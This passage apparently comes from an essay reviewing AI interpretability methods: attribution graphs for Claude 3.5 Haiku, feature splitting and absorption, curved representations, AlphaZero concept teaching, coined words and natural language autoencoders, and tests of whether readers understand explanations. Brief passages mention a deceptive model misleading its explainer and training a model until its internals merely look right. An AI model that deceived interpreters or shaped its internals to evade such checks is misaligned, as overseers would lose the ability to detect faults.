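1. Train a large set of sparse features to stand in for the model's neurons. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the neurons will output from what they receive.
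2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever they fail to reproduce the model's own values, add a correction, so that the final output stays the same.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the activity of the first feature times the weight between the two.

The contributions shown by the arrows leading into a feature add up to the number that determines how active it is. A reader can consider these contributions one at a time, which makes the graph much easier to read than the model. They add up this way only because the method holds part of the model fixed. The graph takes as given the pattern in which attention layers copy information from one place in the text to another.

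In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A shortcut also led directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the longer path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, which changed the output to "Sacramento".

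### Bringing a graph down to human size

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Only about 235 were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word), so looking at one prompt at a time removes nearly all of them. Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows.

A program then prunes the graph, keeping the features and arrows with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. The table shows how different amounts of pruning affected a graph explaining how a model completed an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from remaining nodes other than the corrections.

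| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 of these nodes causes a drop of 4 points, while going from 55 to 27 causes a drop of 12. Even 27 nodes are far more than the four or so chunks a person can hold in mind.

The researchers therefore group features by hand. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers combined the three into one box. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. The published diagrams show these boxes, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the boxes account for. The diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those that indicate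 that a prompt is about mathematics.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, and they chose the published examples from the successes. They write that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for checking. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Outsiders may need longer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that annotating activations by hand took several days in a first experiment, before any attempt to automate the work.

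Each graph covers one output token and takes one to two hours to read. The graphs for a 500-word reply would take 500 to 1,000 hours, even if every word were a single token, and the reader would still have to combine them.

Some graphs also omit the interesting step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features on the option marked B. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that depended on attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to add attention patterns to the graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers.

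### Whose steps does the graph show?

A graph describes the replacement features, which may compute the same answer as the model in a different way. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the uncorrected replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the model was very confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

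The corrections make the outputs match the network's, but the steps may still differ. Suppose a network first works out whether A and B are both true, and then whether C is too. A transcoder could replace both steps with a single feature for "A, B and C". The single feature would give the same answers, and the sparsity penalty favours it because one feature is active instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortening in a toy model whose true steps are known.

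Something similar may happen in real models. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder that handled each layer separately produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues see this mainly as an advantage because the result is easier to read, but they acknowledge that it can hide steps the model takes. An explanation that hid such steps would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms.

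Experiments on the original model can catch such errors. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features, the effects on later features broadly agreed with the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order. In a broader test of the replacement, predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

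### Parts that depend on one another

Olah's argument depends on a person being able to understand each part independently. In the example with 100 inputs, suppose any two of the 20 parts could affect each other. There are 190 pairs, each with ten inputs and 1,024 cases, so the reader would have to check 194,560 cases instead of 640.

The effect of a sparse feature often depends on context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature from a model in many contexts and measured how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Removing a reusable part should push the scores in roughly the same direction every time, but few features behaved this way. The effects of features involved in context-dependent operations mostly varied widely, unlike those of features tied to fixed information, such as a fact about something. A reader may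 therefore know exactly what activates a feature but be unable to predict its effect.

A feature can have different effects in different prompts and still be understandable if its meaning stays the same. A program can use the variable "temperature" to turn on the heating in one line and to print a warning in another, and programmers can still follow it because the variable means the same thing in both. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. The connection to law hardly mattered when the model was naming a capital, but it might matter a great deal in another prompt. The feature's label would still be correct, but a reader needs the rest of the graph to know which part of the label is relevant.

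Labels with hidden exceptions are a more serious problem. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that does not respond to New York or Los Angeles, because more specific features respond to those two instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. *DECODE* (2026) points out that such a feature seems to have a single meaning when someone examines it in isolation, so tests that look at one feature at a time miss the problem. The reader has to know about the New York feature as well to discover that the American cities feature leaves out New York.

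### More parts than anyone can read

Reading short labels for all 30 million features, at ten seconds each, would take over 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Even with that many features, reconstructions of the activity of the model's neurons had an error of about 22 percent. Part of that error probably comes from rarer concepts that the list has no room for.

A longer list of features would reduce the error but might not be easier to understand. Suppose that images of digits vary only in which of the ten digits they show and which of three pens was used. An autoencoder could describe them with 13 features, one for each digit and each pen, and two would be active for every image. With room for 30 features, it could instead use one for each combination, such as "7 in thick pen". Only one feature would then be active for each image, which would lower the penalty. But the reader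 would have to understand 30 labels instead of 13, and no single label would cover every 7.

This is called feature splitting, and something like it happens in large models. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping related features by hand compensates for the splitting on one prompt, but the next prompt may activate different members of the same group.

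Olah's reply to the problem of size is that operating systems are also very large, yet people often manage to understand them eventually. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped to find larger structures built from features, comparable to the organs of a body, and suggested that AI could do much of the reading if nothing else worked. The larger structures would help a human reader most, because the reader could treat each one as a single chunk. But Olah called these ideas extremely speculative. Having AI read the features also doesn't solve the problem, because a person who wants to understand the model still needs a summary short enough to read.

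Another hope is that a model uses only a small part of itself at a time. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a language model's network of calculations, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the model's most probable outputs. This supports pruning away the rest when explaining why the model gave its most likely answer, though a person may still be unable to read what is left.

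### Features that form curves

Some properties do not fit well into separate directions. If a network stored the day of the week as a position along a straight line from Monday to Sunday, a neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold could pick out everything before Wednesday or everything after it, but not Wednesday alone. If the network instead spaced the seven days evenly around a circle, which takes two directions, a neuron could measure how far the activation points towards Wednesday. Wednesday would score 1, Tuesday and Thursday would score 0.62 and the other days would score less, so a threshold of 0.8 would pick out Wednesday. The same method works for each of the other days.

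Bhalla and colleagues found curves and curved surfaces of this kind for days, temperatures, ages and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. This suggests that the model uses the curve and that the curve is not just an artifact of PCA.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines one curve in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text whose lines have a fixed maximum length, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. In one example, the limit was 50 characters and the line had reached 42, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would need a new line.

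The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Replacing the model's position on this curve with the position for another count changed its decision about whether to start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the position in the line with ten sparse features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges for higher counts. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a more exact position. The curve and the features both fit the data well, but the curve is a shorter description because a reader only has to think of one number moving along a path. If the model had ten features for the position and ten for the line's maximum length, a reader would also have up to 100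 pairs to compare. When both quantities are described as curves, the model compares them by rotating one curve to line up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

Nobody can picture a curve in six dimensions, so the researchers had to draw it as two three-dimensional views. But readers can do without the picture, as they can with the high-dimensional sphere, because a single number gives the position along the curve. The curve leaves readers with less to remember without requiring them to imagine much more.

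Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two groups of features that can be described separately. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the wrong last one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose study Ameisen and colleagues discuss, instead found that language models represent numbers on a helix. Position along the helix gives a number's size, and position around it works like a clock. On a clock with ten hours, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the final digit of 6 + 9. A reader who knows this can work out the final digit of any sum without a table of pairs. But neither description seems complete.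 Some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit on the clock, and some less important features may only be fragments of it.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves explain three known problems with sparse autoencoders. Two training runs may place features at different points on the same circle, producing different but equally good lists of features. Strengthening one feature pushes the activation off the circle instead of along it, which may be why changing a single feature often has little effect or an unexpected one. A feature that covers a short piece of a curve may make sense only alongside the features that cover the rest. The account is plausible, but it does not establish how much curves contribute to each problem.

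So far, researchers have mostly found curves by looking for concepts they already had in mind, such as a count or a date. Gurnee and colleagues say this takes a lot of time and becomes difficult when a concept has no obvious scale. Bhalla and colleagues tested an automatic method that looks for groups of features that are active together either often or almost never. It found known curves and new ones, but they consider it unreliable because many features belong partly to one structure and partly to another.

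### Parts without a familiar meaning

A network could also have perfectly independent parts that match no human concept. Olah recognized this in 2022 and was dissatisfied with defining a feature as a meaningful property that people can put into words, because that excludes features people do not understand. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, whatever they turn out to be. But this weakens the link between the argument's conclusion and its purpose, since people might be unable to read those units.

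People also mislabel features they think they understand. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* refers to a feature whose label looks right until someone tests it on a word like "coffins". Even in addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could test every pair of two-digit numbers, their first labels were often wrong. For example, they labeled a feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A reader who trusted that label would wrongly expect the feature to respond to 7 plus 8. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labels must be for dozens of similar features involved in refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

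### How much the parts have to do

By late 2026, few researchers would defend the simplest version of the idea, that every feature is one direction with one meaning and a long enough list of features explains the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes five problems: features that never activate, duplicate features, feature splitting, feature absorption, and feature lists that change between training runs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse features can overlap with one another and have multiple hidden meanings.

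Researchers disagree about what should replace it. Bhalla and colleagues want to treat curves and surfaces as the basic units. Ameisen and colleagues expect to need features at several levels of generality at once, such as "city", "American city" and "New York". Others train networks to be sparse from the start, which makes their parts easier to read but has so far made the networks somewhat less capable.

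Researchers also disagree about the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish six approaches, including an "ambitious" one that seeks a complete understanding of how a model works and a "pragmatic" one that seeks useful results on particular safety tasks. The objections are much more serious for the ambitious approach, which requires identifying nearly all the parts and their connections, and finding a way for a person to hold them in mind. An engineer who only wants to detect one kind of harmful request can use a feature that does so reliably, even if nobody has interpreted the other 30 million features. The engineer still has to test that feature on unusual cases, because it could fail on the very request that matters.

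## Explaining concepts for which people have no word

Suppose researchers have isolated a direction in a network's activations that is active only in certain cases and reliably changes the output, but nobody can say what those cases have in common. Any label would be a guess, though the researchers could still show readers examples, teach the concept the way people teach a skill, or have another model describe it.

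### Examples instead of definitions

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) proposed a display called a semantic dictionary. They used GoogLeNet, an image classifier that applies the same detectors at every position in an image. The activation at one position is a list of hundreds of numbers, one for each detector. The semantic dictionary replaces each number with a picture generated to activate that detector strongly, and puts the most active detectors first. A reader who points at part of a photograph of a Labrador sees pictures that resemble a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

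These pictures keep details that a label would drop. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, amounts of droop and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would make them look identical. Other things look familiar but are hard to name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. According to the 2018 article, a network may also learn abstractions that seem alien to people and that language could not describe at all.

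A reader still has to work out what the examples have in common, and several answers may fit. People tend to guess something familiar, as many participants did with the social media algorithms. Some detectors also respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars, and a single picture may show only one of them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggest making several deliberately different pictures for each detector. It would also help to show similar things that don't activate the detector, because an ear that fails to activate it rules out some of the reader's guesses.

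Examples also do not reduce the number of parts. A layer of GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons if each position counts separately, so the 2018 article combines neurons that are active together into a few groups and shows one picture for each group. Grouping loses some information, and the program must calculate new groups for each image.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

A teacher can check whether the examples taught the concept by asking the learner to apply it to a new case. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with some of the best chess players in the world in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The researchers wanted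 to find concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not, but that a person could learn.

1. They looked for layers whose activations varied in more ways for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857.
2. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Concepts that matter there are likely to be ones AlphaZero learned late.
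3. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a sparse direction along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every move. If the activations at some move were (2, 5, 1) for the better line and (2, 3, 1) for the worse one, the direction (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 3.
4. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
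5. They removed another 27.1 percent of the remainder because directions from human games could reproduce them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive the last two stages. The final stage measures novelty using AlphaZero's activations. A concept that passes it therefore fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but a human player may still have thought of it.

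Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts, three or four each. They first solved puzzles on their own, usually four per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally they solved new ones. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

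| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, let a black pawn attack it, and only then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, although the extra bishop move seems to achieve nothing. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

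All four players improved, but the experiment, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept, is tiny. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. No comparison group practised on other positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero, as the researchers acknowledge.

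It also doesn't show whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts or different ones that lead to some of the same moves. The researchers described some concepts in their own words but warn that these descriptions may be incomplete. They also admit that it may be unclear what the examples of one concept have in common.

Chess suits this method unusually well because a program can identify the best move and the learners had spent their lives on the game. A newcomer shown the same bishop move would have to remember the position piece by piece, and would probably learn nothing about queen sacrifices.

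### New words

The grandmasters could learn concepts without naming them, but people need a name to discuss a concept. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words that both people and models can use. It argues that familiar words make researchers too quick to see human concepts in networks. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. A new word would have reminded them that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

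A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers. A programmer can add a new word by giving it its own list and using the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts only that list until the model gives the desired kind of answer whenever the word appears. Since nothing else changes, the model responds to requests without the new word as it did before.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this with three words on Gemma, a small language model from Google:

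- The first was for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never managed to write answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words when asked in ordinary English, but often did with the new word.
- The second was for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a number chosen at random. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
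- The third was for whatever Gemma itself rated as a good answer. Requests for extremely good answers in this sense got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, and requests for the opposite got 3.2.

Only the third word stands for a concept that came from the model, and people learned little from that word. Readers could tell that Gemma rated effusive recipes highly and refusals poorly, but only from examples, as with a semantic dictionary.

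Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim defend new words against the objection that a longer description in existing words can express anything. They argue that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". But a new word helps only people who have learned it, and unfamiliar names slowed readers down in the alien-rule experiments.

A follow-up suggests that a model can help define the word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words for properties such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. They then asked the model what each word meant, though it had never seen a definition. To test a description, they put it into a request in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples.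 The new words covered 92 percent of this distance on average. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the first model's answers, covered 83 percent, and the most common one-word synonyms covered 25 percent.

The experiment also showed that a description can work on a model even when it means nothing to a person. One new word meant "in a single sentence", and Gemma offered "lack" as one of its synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a larger Google model, shortened its typical answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

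A description can also pass the test and still mislead. The description for the "wrong answers" word included, among other things, an instruction to reply with a random string of characters. This description covered 127 percent of the distance, because gibberish is even more wrong than the training examples. But someone reading it would expect gibberish from a model that had learned to give ordinary wrong answers.

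### Having another model read the parts

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, too many for teaching or coining words to be practical. Researchers therefore often have a language model write the labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) says that OpenAI first automated this in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and that others later applied it to sparse features. A label gets a high score if it predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on other text. But a label can also score well by describing something that merely tends to occur with what the neuron or feature responds to, so it may fail on different data.

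A newer method describes the whole activation instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two altered copies of a language model to work together.

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description in English.
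2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and corrects the reconstructor's errors.

The reason for this detour, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains for general readers, is that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. The researchers measure success by the share of the variation between activations that survives the trip through English:

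$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. Because the errors are squared, a score of 0.75 means the reconstruction's typical error is half that of guessing the mean.

The descriptions helped researchers discover why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, AI agents looking for the cause of bad behaviour deliberately trained into a model did better with these descriptions than with other tools.

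A label or description of this kind is the same for every reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should explain itself in conversation, as a tutor would. It would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations before the user asks, and introduce ideas just beyond what the user could manage alone. It could teach an AlphaZero concept to a chess player who understands sacrifices but not slow manoeuvres by giving the concept a temporary name, setting puzzles on it and answering questions. This would suit the limits of memory, since the model could wait until one idea had become a chunk before adding the next.

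So far this is a proposal, and it would be hard to test. The user's replies shape the explanation, so no two people receive the same one, and researchers cannot easily compare methods or repeat an experiment. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users, but the most important test would still be whether the user can do something useful afterwards, such as debug a model faster. An explanation that suits a language model may not suit a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes simple predictive models designed for AI agents to read. It uses language models to judge how readable these predictive models are, and leaves open how well those judgments reflect what people can understand.

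### Trusting an explainer nobody understands

One objection is that the person has exchanged one network they do not understand for another. Šekrst and Geld argue more specifically that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

False descriptions can score well in this way. When a text mentions a dynasty, the verbalizer sometimes names a particular king whom the text doesn't mention. The reconstructor may still learn to associate that name with texts about the dynasty, and so produce nearly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such details are often false while the general theme is right. They advise looking for themes and putting more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

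The training also does not require the verbalizer to write English that a person can read. The verbalizer writes normal English because both copies first learned from ordinary summaries of texts, and because a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. This may be a disadvantage when a concept has no name. The description will sound just as fluent, but it can only use the nearest familiar words, and the reader cannot tell how near they are.

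A better check is to change the description and see how the model responds. In one example, the model had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to mention a mouse, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. The description had therefore picked out something that affects the output. But adding "mouse" to an activation might push any model towards mice, whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. Šekrst and Geld raise the same doubt about an experiment in which editing a description changed which answers the model apparently expected to earn a reward. The edit could have changed a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

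The faulty training data are more convincing evidence than the description that led to them, because anyone can look at the data without trusting the description. An explainer used this way only has to suggest where to look. A wrong suggestion wastes some time, but if the explainer misses a problem, an investigator may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

Researchers can also test an explainer on questions whose answers they know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal something a model knows but has not said, show that a hint misled it, or expose an invented fact. Scores on every test rose early in training, but further training lowered some of them. This supports Šekrst and Geld, since the training rewards only accurate reconstruction. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) likewise notes that the rate of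 false claims does not fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing reduced that rate and improved the test scores by changing the method, including by drawing on several layers and positions at once.

People rely on many instruments they do not understand because they have checked them on known cases. A thermometer that is accurate in ice water and boiling water is probably accurate in between. The same reasoning is weaker for a concept without a name, because all the known cases involve things people can already describe.

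The explainer could also share the faults of the model it explains. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model would make a poor tutor, and prefer methods that examine the network's internals when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its activations, so that a false account would have to stay consistent with every change. The 2018 article warned of a similar problem: if developers train a model until its internals look right in a display, the display may become misleading.

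### Will the concepts become stranger?

How often explainers will need such methods depends on whether more capable models use concepts further from ours. In 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues mentioned alien abstractions only as a possibility. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between models' concepts and ours to widen, because they argue that a machine that does what no person can do must know something that people do not. They call the opposite view automatic convergence. On that view, larger models will eventually close the gap, since language models have come to share more concepts with people as they went from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code. They reply that this may have been true while machines were catching up with people.

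Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can outperform people by calculating more or by using existing knowledge in new ways, so superhuman performance doesn't necessarily mean that it has concepts people lack. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division without having any such concepts.

The best evidence for convergence also comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong matches between AlphaZero's activations and concepts that human players use. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it cannot have copied these concepts from people, as a language model could from human writing. Presumably, noticing them helps any player win. But the researchers were looking for human concepts, so the matches do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge has no human counterpart.

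Models may also grow more alike without becoming more like people. The word "lack" shortened the answers of both Gemma and Gemini, though no person would take it as a request for brevity. This is only weak evidence, because both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data.

The AlphaZero concepts lie in between. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination and where AlphaZero used it surprised them. If most unfamiliar concepts are like this, a good teacher can build them from chunks the learner already has. But the selection method favoured such concepts, because it kept only those that a weaker program could learn from a few examples, and it may have discarded stranger ones. It also looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late, so it cannot show whether stranger concepts become more common as a model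 improves. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the search at several stages of training and test what share of the concepts from each stage people could learn.

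## Checking whether the reader has understood

Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters new puzzles instead of asking whether they now understood AlphaZero's moves. Asking would have been less reliable, because people are poor judges of their own understanding, especially of how things work.

### Why readers overrate their understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure.

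1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People's ratings of how well they understood devices fell after they tried to explain them, by about half a standard deviation in two of the experiments. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or recipes, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain it. People who don't know a capital find out when they try to name it, but people who can't explain how a zip works can still use one and name its parts, so they may not notice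 the gap in their understanding.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several likely causes. One is that people who can name the main parts of a system often assume they also understand what happens inside those parts. A reader of an attribution graph with boxes labelled "Texas" and "capital" could easily make this mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works.

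Experts can also overrate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. In their own experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history while doing memory tasks. Harder tasks did not directly make students overrate their understanding more, but students who did worse on the tasks tended to overrate it more. This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is only weak evidence that straining memory causes people to overrate their understanding.

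Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people reading explanations of a model. The model used 100 decision trees and seven variables to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment. For each loan, participants could see how much each variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. They rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale.

| When participants rated themselves | 40 people with a supervisor | 107 people online |
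|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions had five possible answers and two had three, so someone guessing would average about 1.9 correct answers (6/5 + 2/3). The online participants averaged 2.66 and the supervised ones 2.85. Participants did not become more modest after taking the test until they saw the results, so readers can get most of a test wrong without noticing.

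The explanations may have contributed to the illusion, because they give each variable a single number for each loan and don't show how the variables interact. But everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so there was no comparison group. Some participants may have done better than chance simply because they knew something about loans.

### Designing a prediction test

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) presents a test that deals with this problem. A similar test for the digit classifier could work as follows.

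1. Choose a task that the explanation should help with. A postal worker who has to decide which envelopes to check by hand needs to predict which digits the classifier will misread. An engineer might need to predict what happens after switching off a neuron.
2. Hold back images that do not appear in the explanation. Otherwise readers can remember the answers or read them off the page.
3. Give one group the explanation. Let a comparison group study the same example images and answers for the same time without it.
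4. Ask everyone to predict the classifier's output for the new images, then for altered versions of images whose original output they have seen. Score every answer, including the ones a reader would rather skip.

The choice of images matters too, since readers could score well on ordinary ones just by reading the digits. Suppose each question offers two possible outputs, the true digit and one it might be mistaken for. If the classifier is wrong on half of the images, someone who just reads the digits will get half the questions right, the same as by guessing. Likewise, half of the alterations should change the classifier's output, so that always answering "no change" is right only half the time. The score then measures how well a reader can anticipate mistakes, and will usually be lower than the reader's accuracy in everyday use.

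Suppose one reader gets 15 of 20 such questions right. There are 2<sup>20</sup> equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers for someone who guesses, and the chance of 15 or more right answers is

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\Big/2^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 2\%$$

A reader who answers 15 of 20 questions correctly is probably not guessing, but may not have needed the explanation. If people who have seen only examples are right 70 percent of the time, they have a 42 percent chance of getting at least 15 right. If an explanation raises a reader's true accuracy to 80 percent, they will still get fewer than 15 right about one time in five.

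Twenty answers from one person cannot show whether the explanation helped. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher needs about 290 answers from each group. That is about 15 readers per group answering 20 questions each. In practice the study needs more readers, because answers from the same person are not independent. Picking out the best reader afterwards would also be misleading, since typically one in 50 people who guess will score 15 or more out of 20.

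### What the tests have found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One judged whether a film review was positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students made predictions before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum of a few features.
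- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output whenever it applies.
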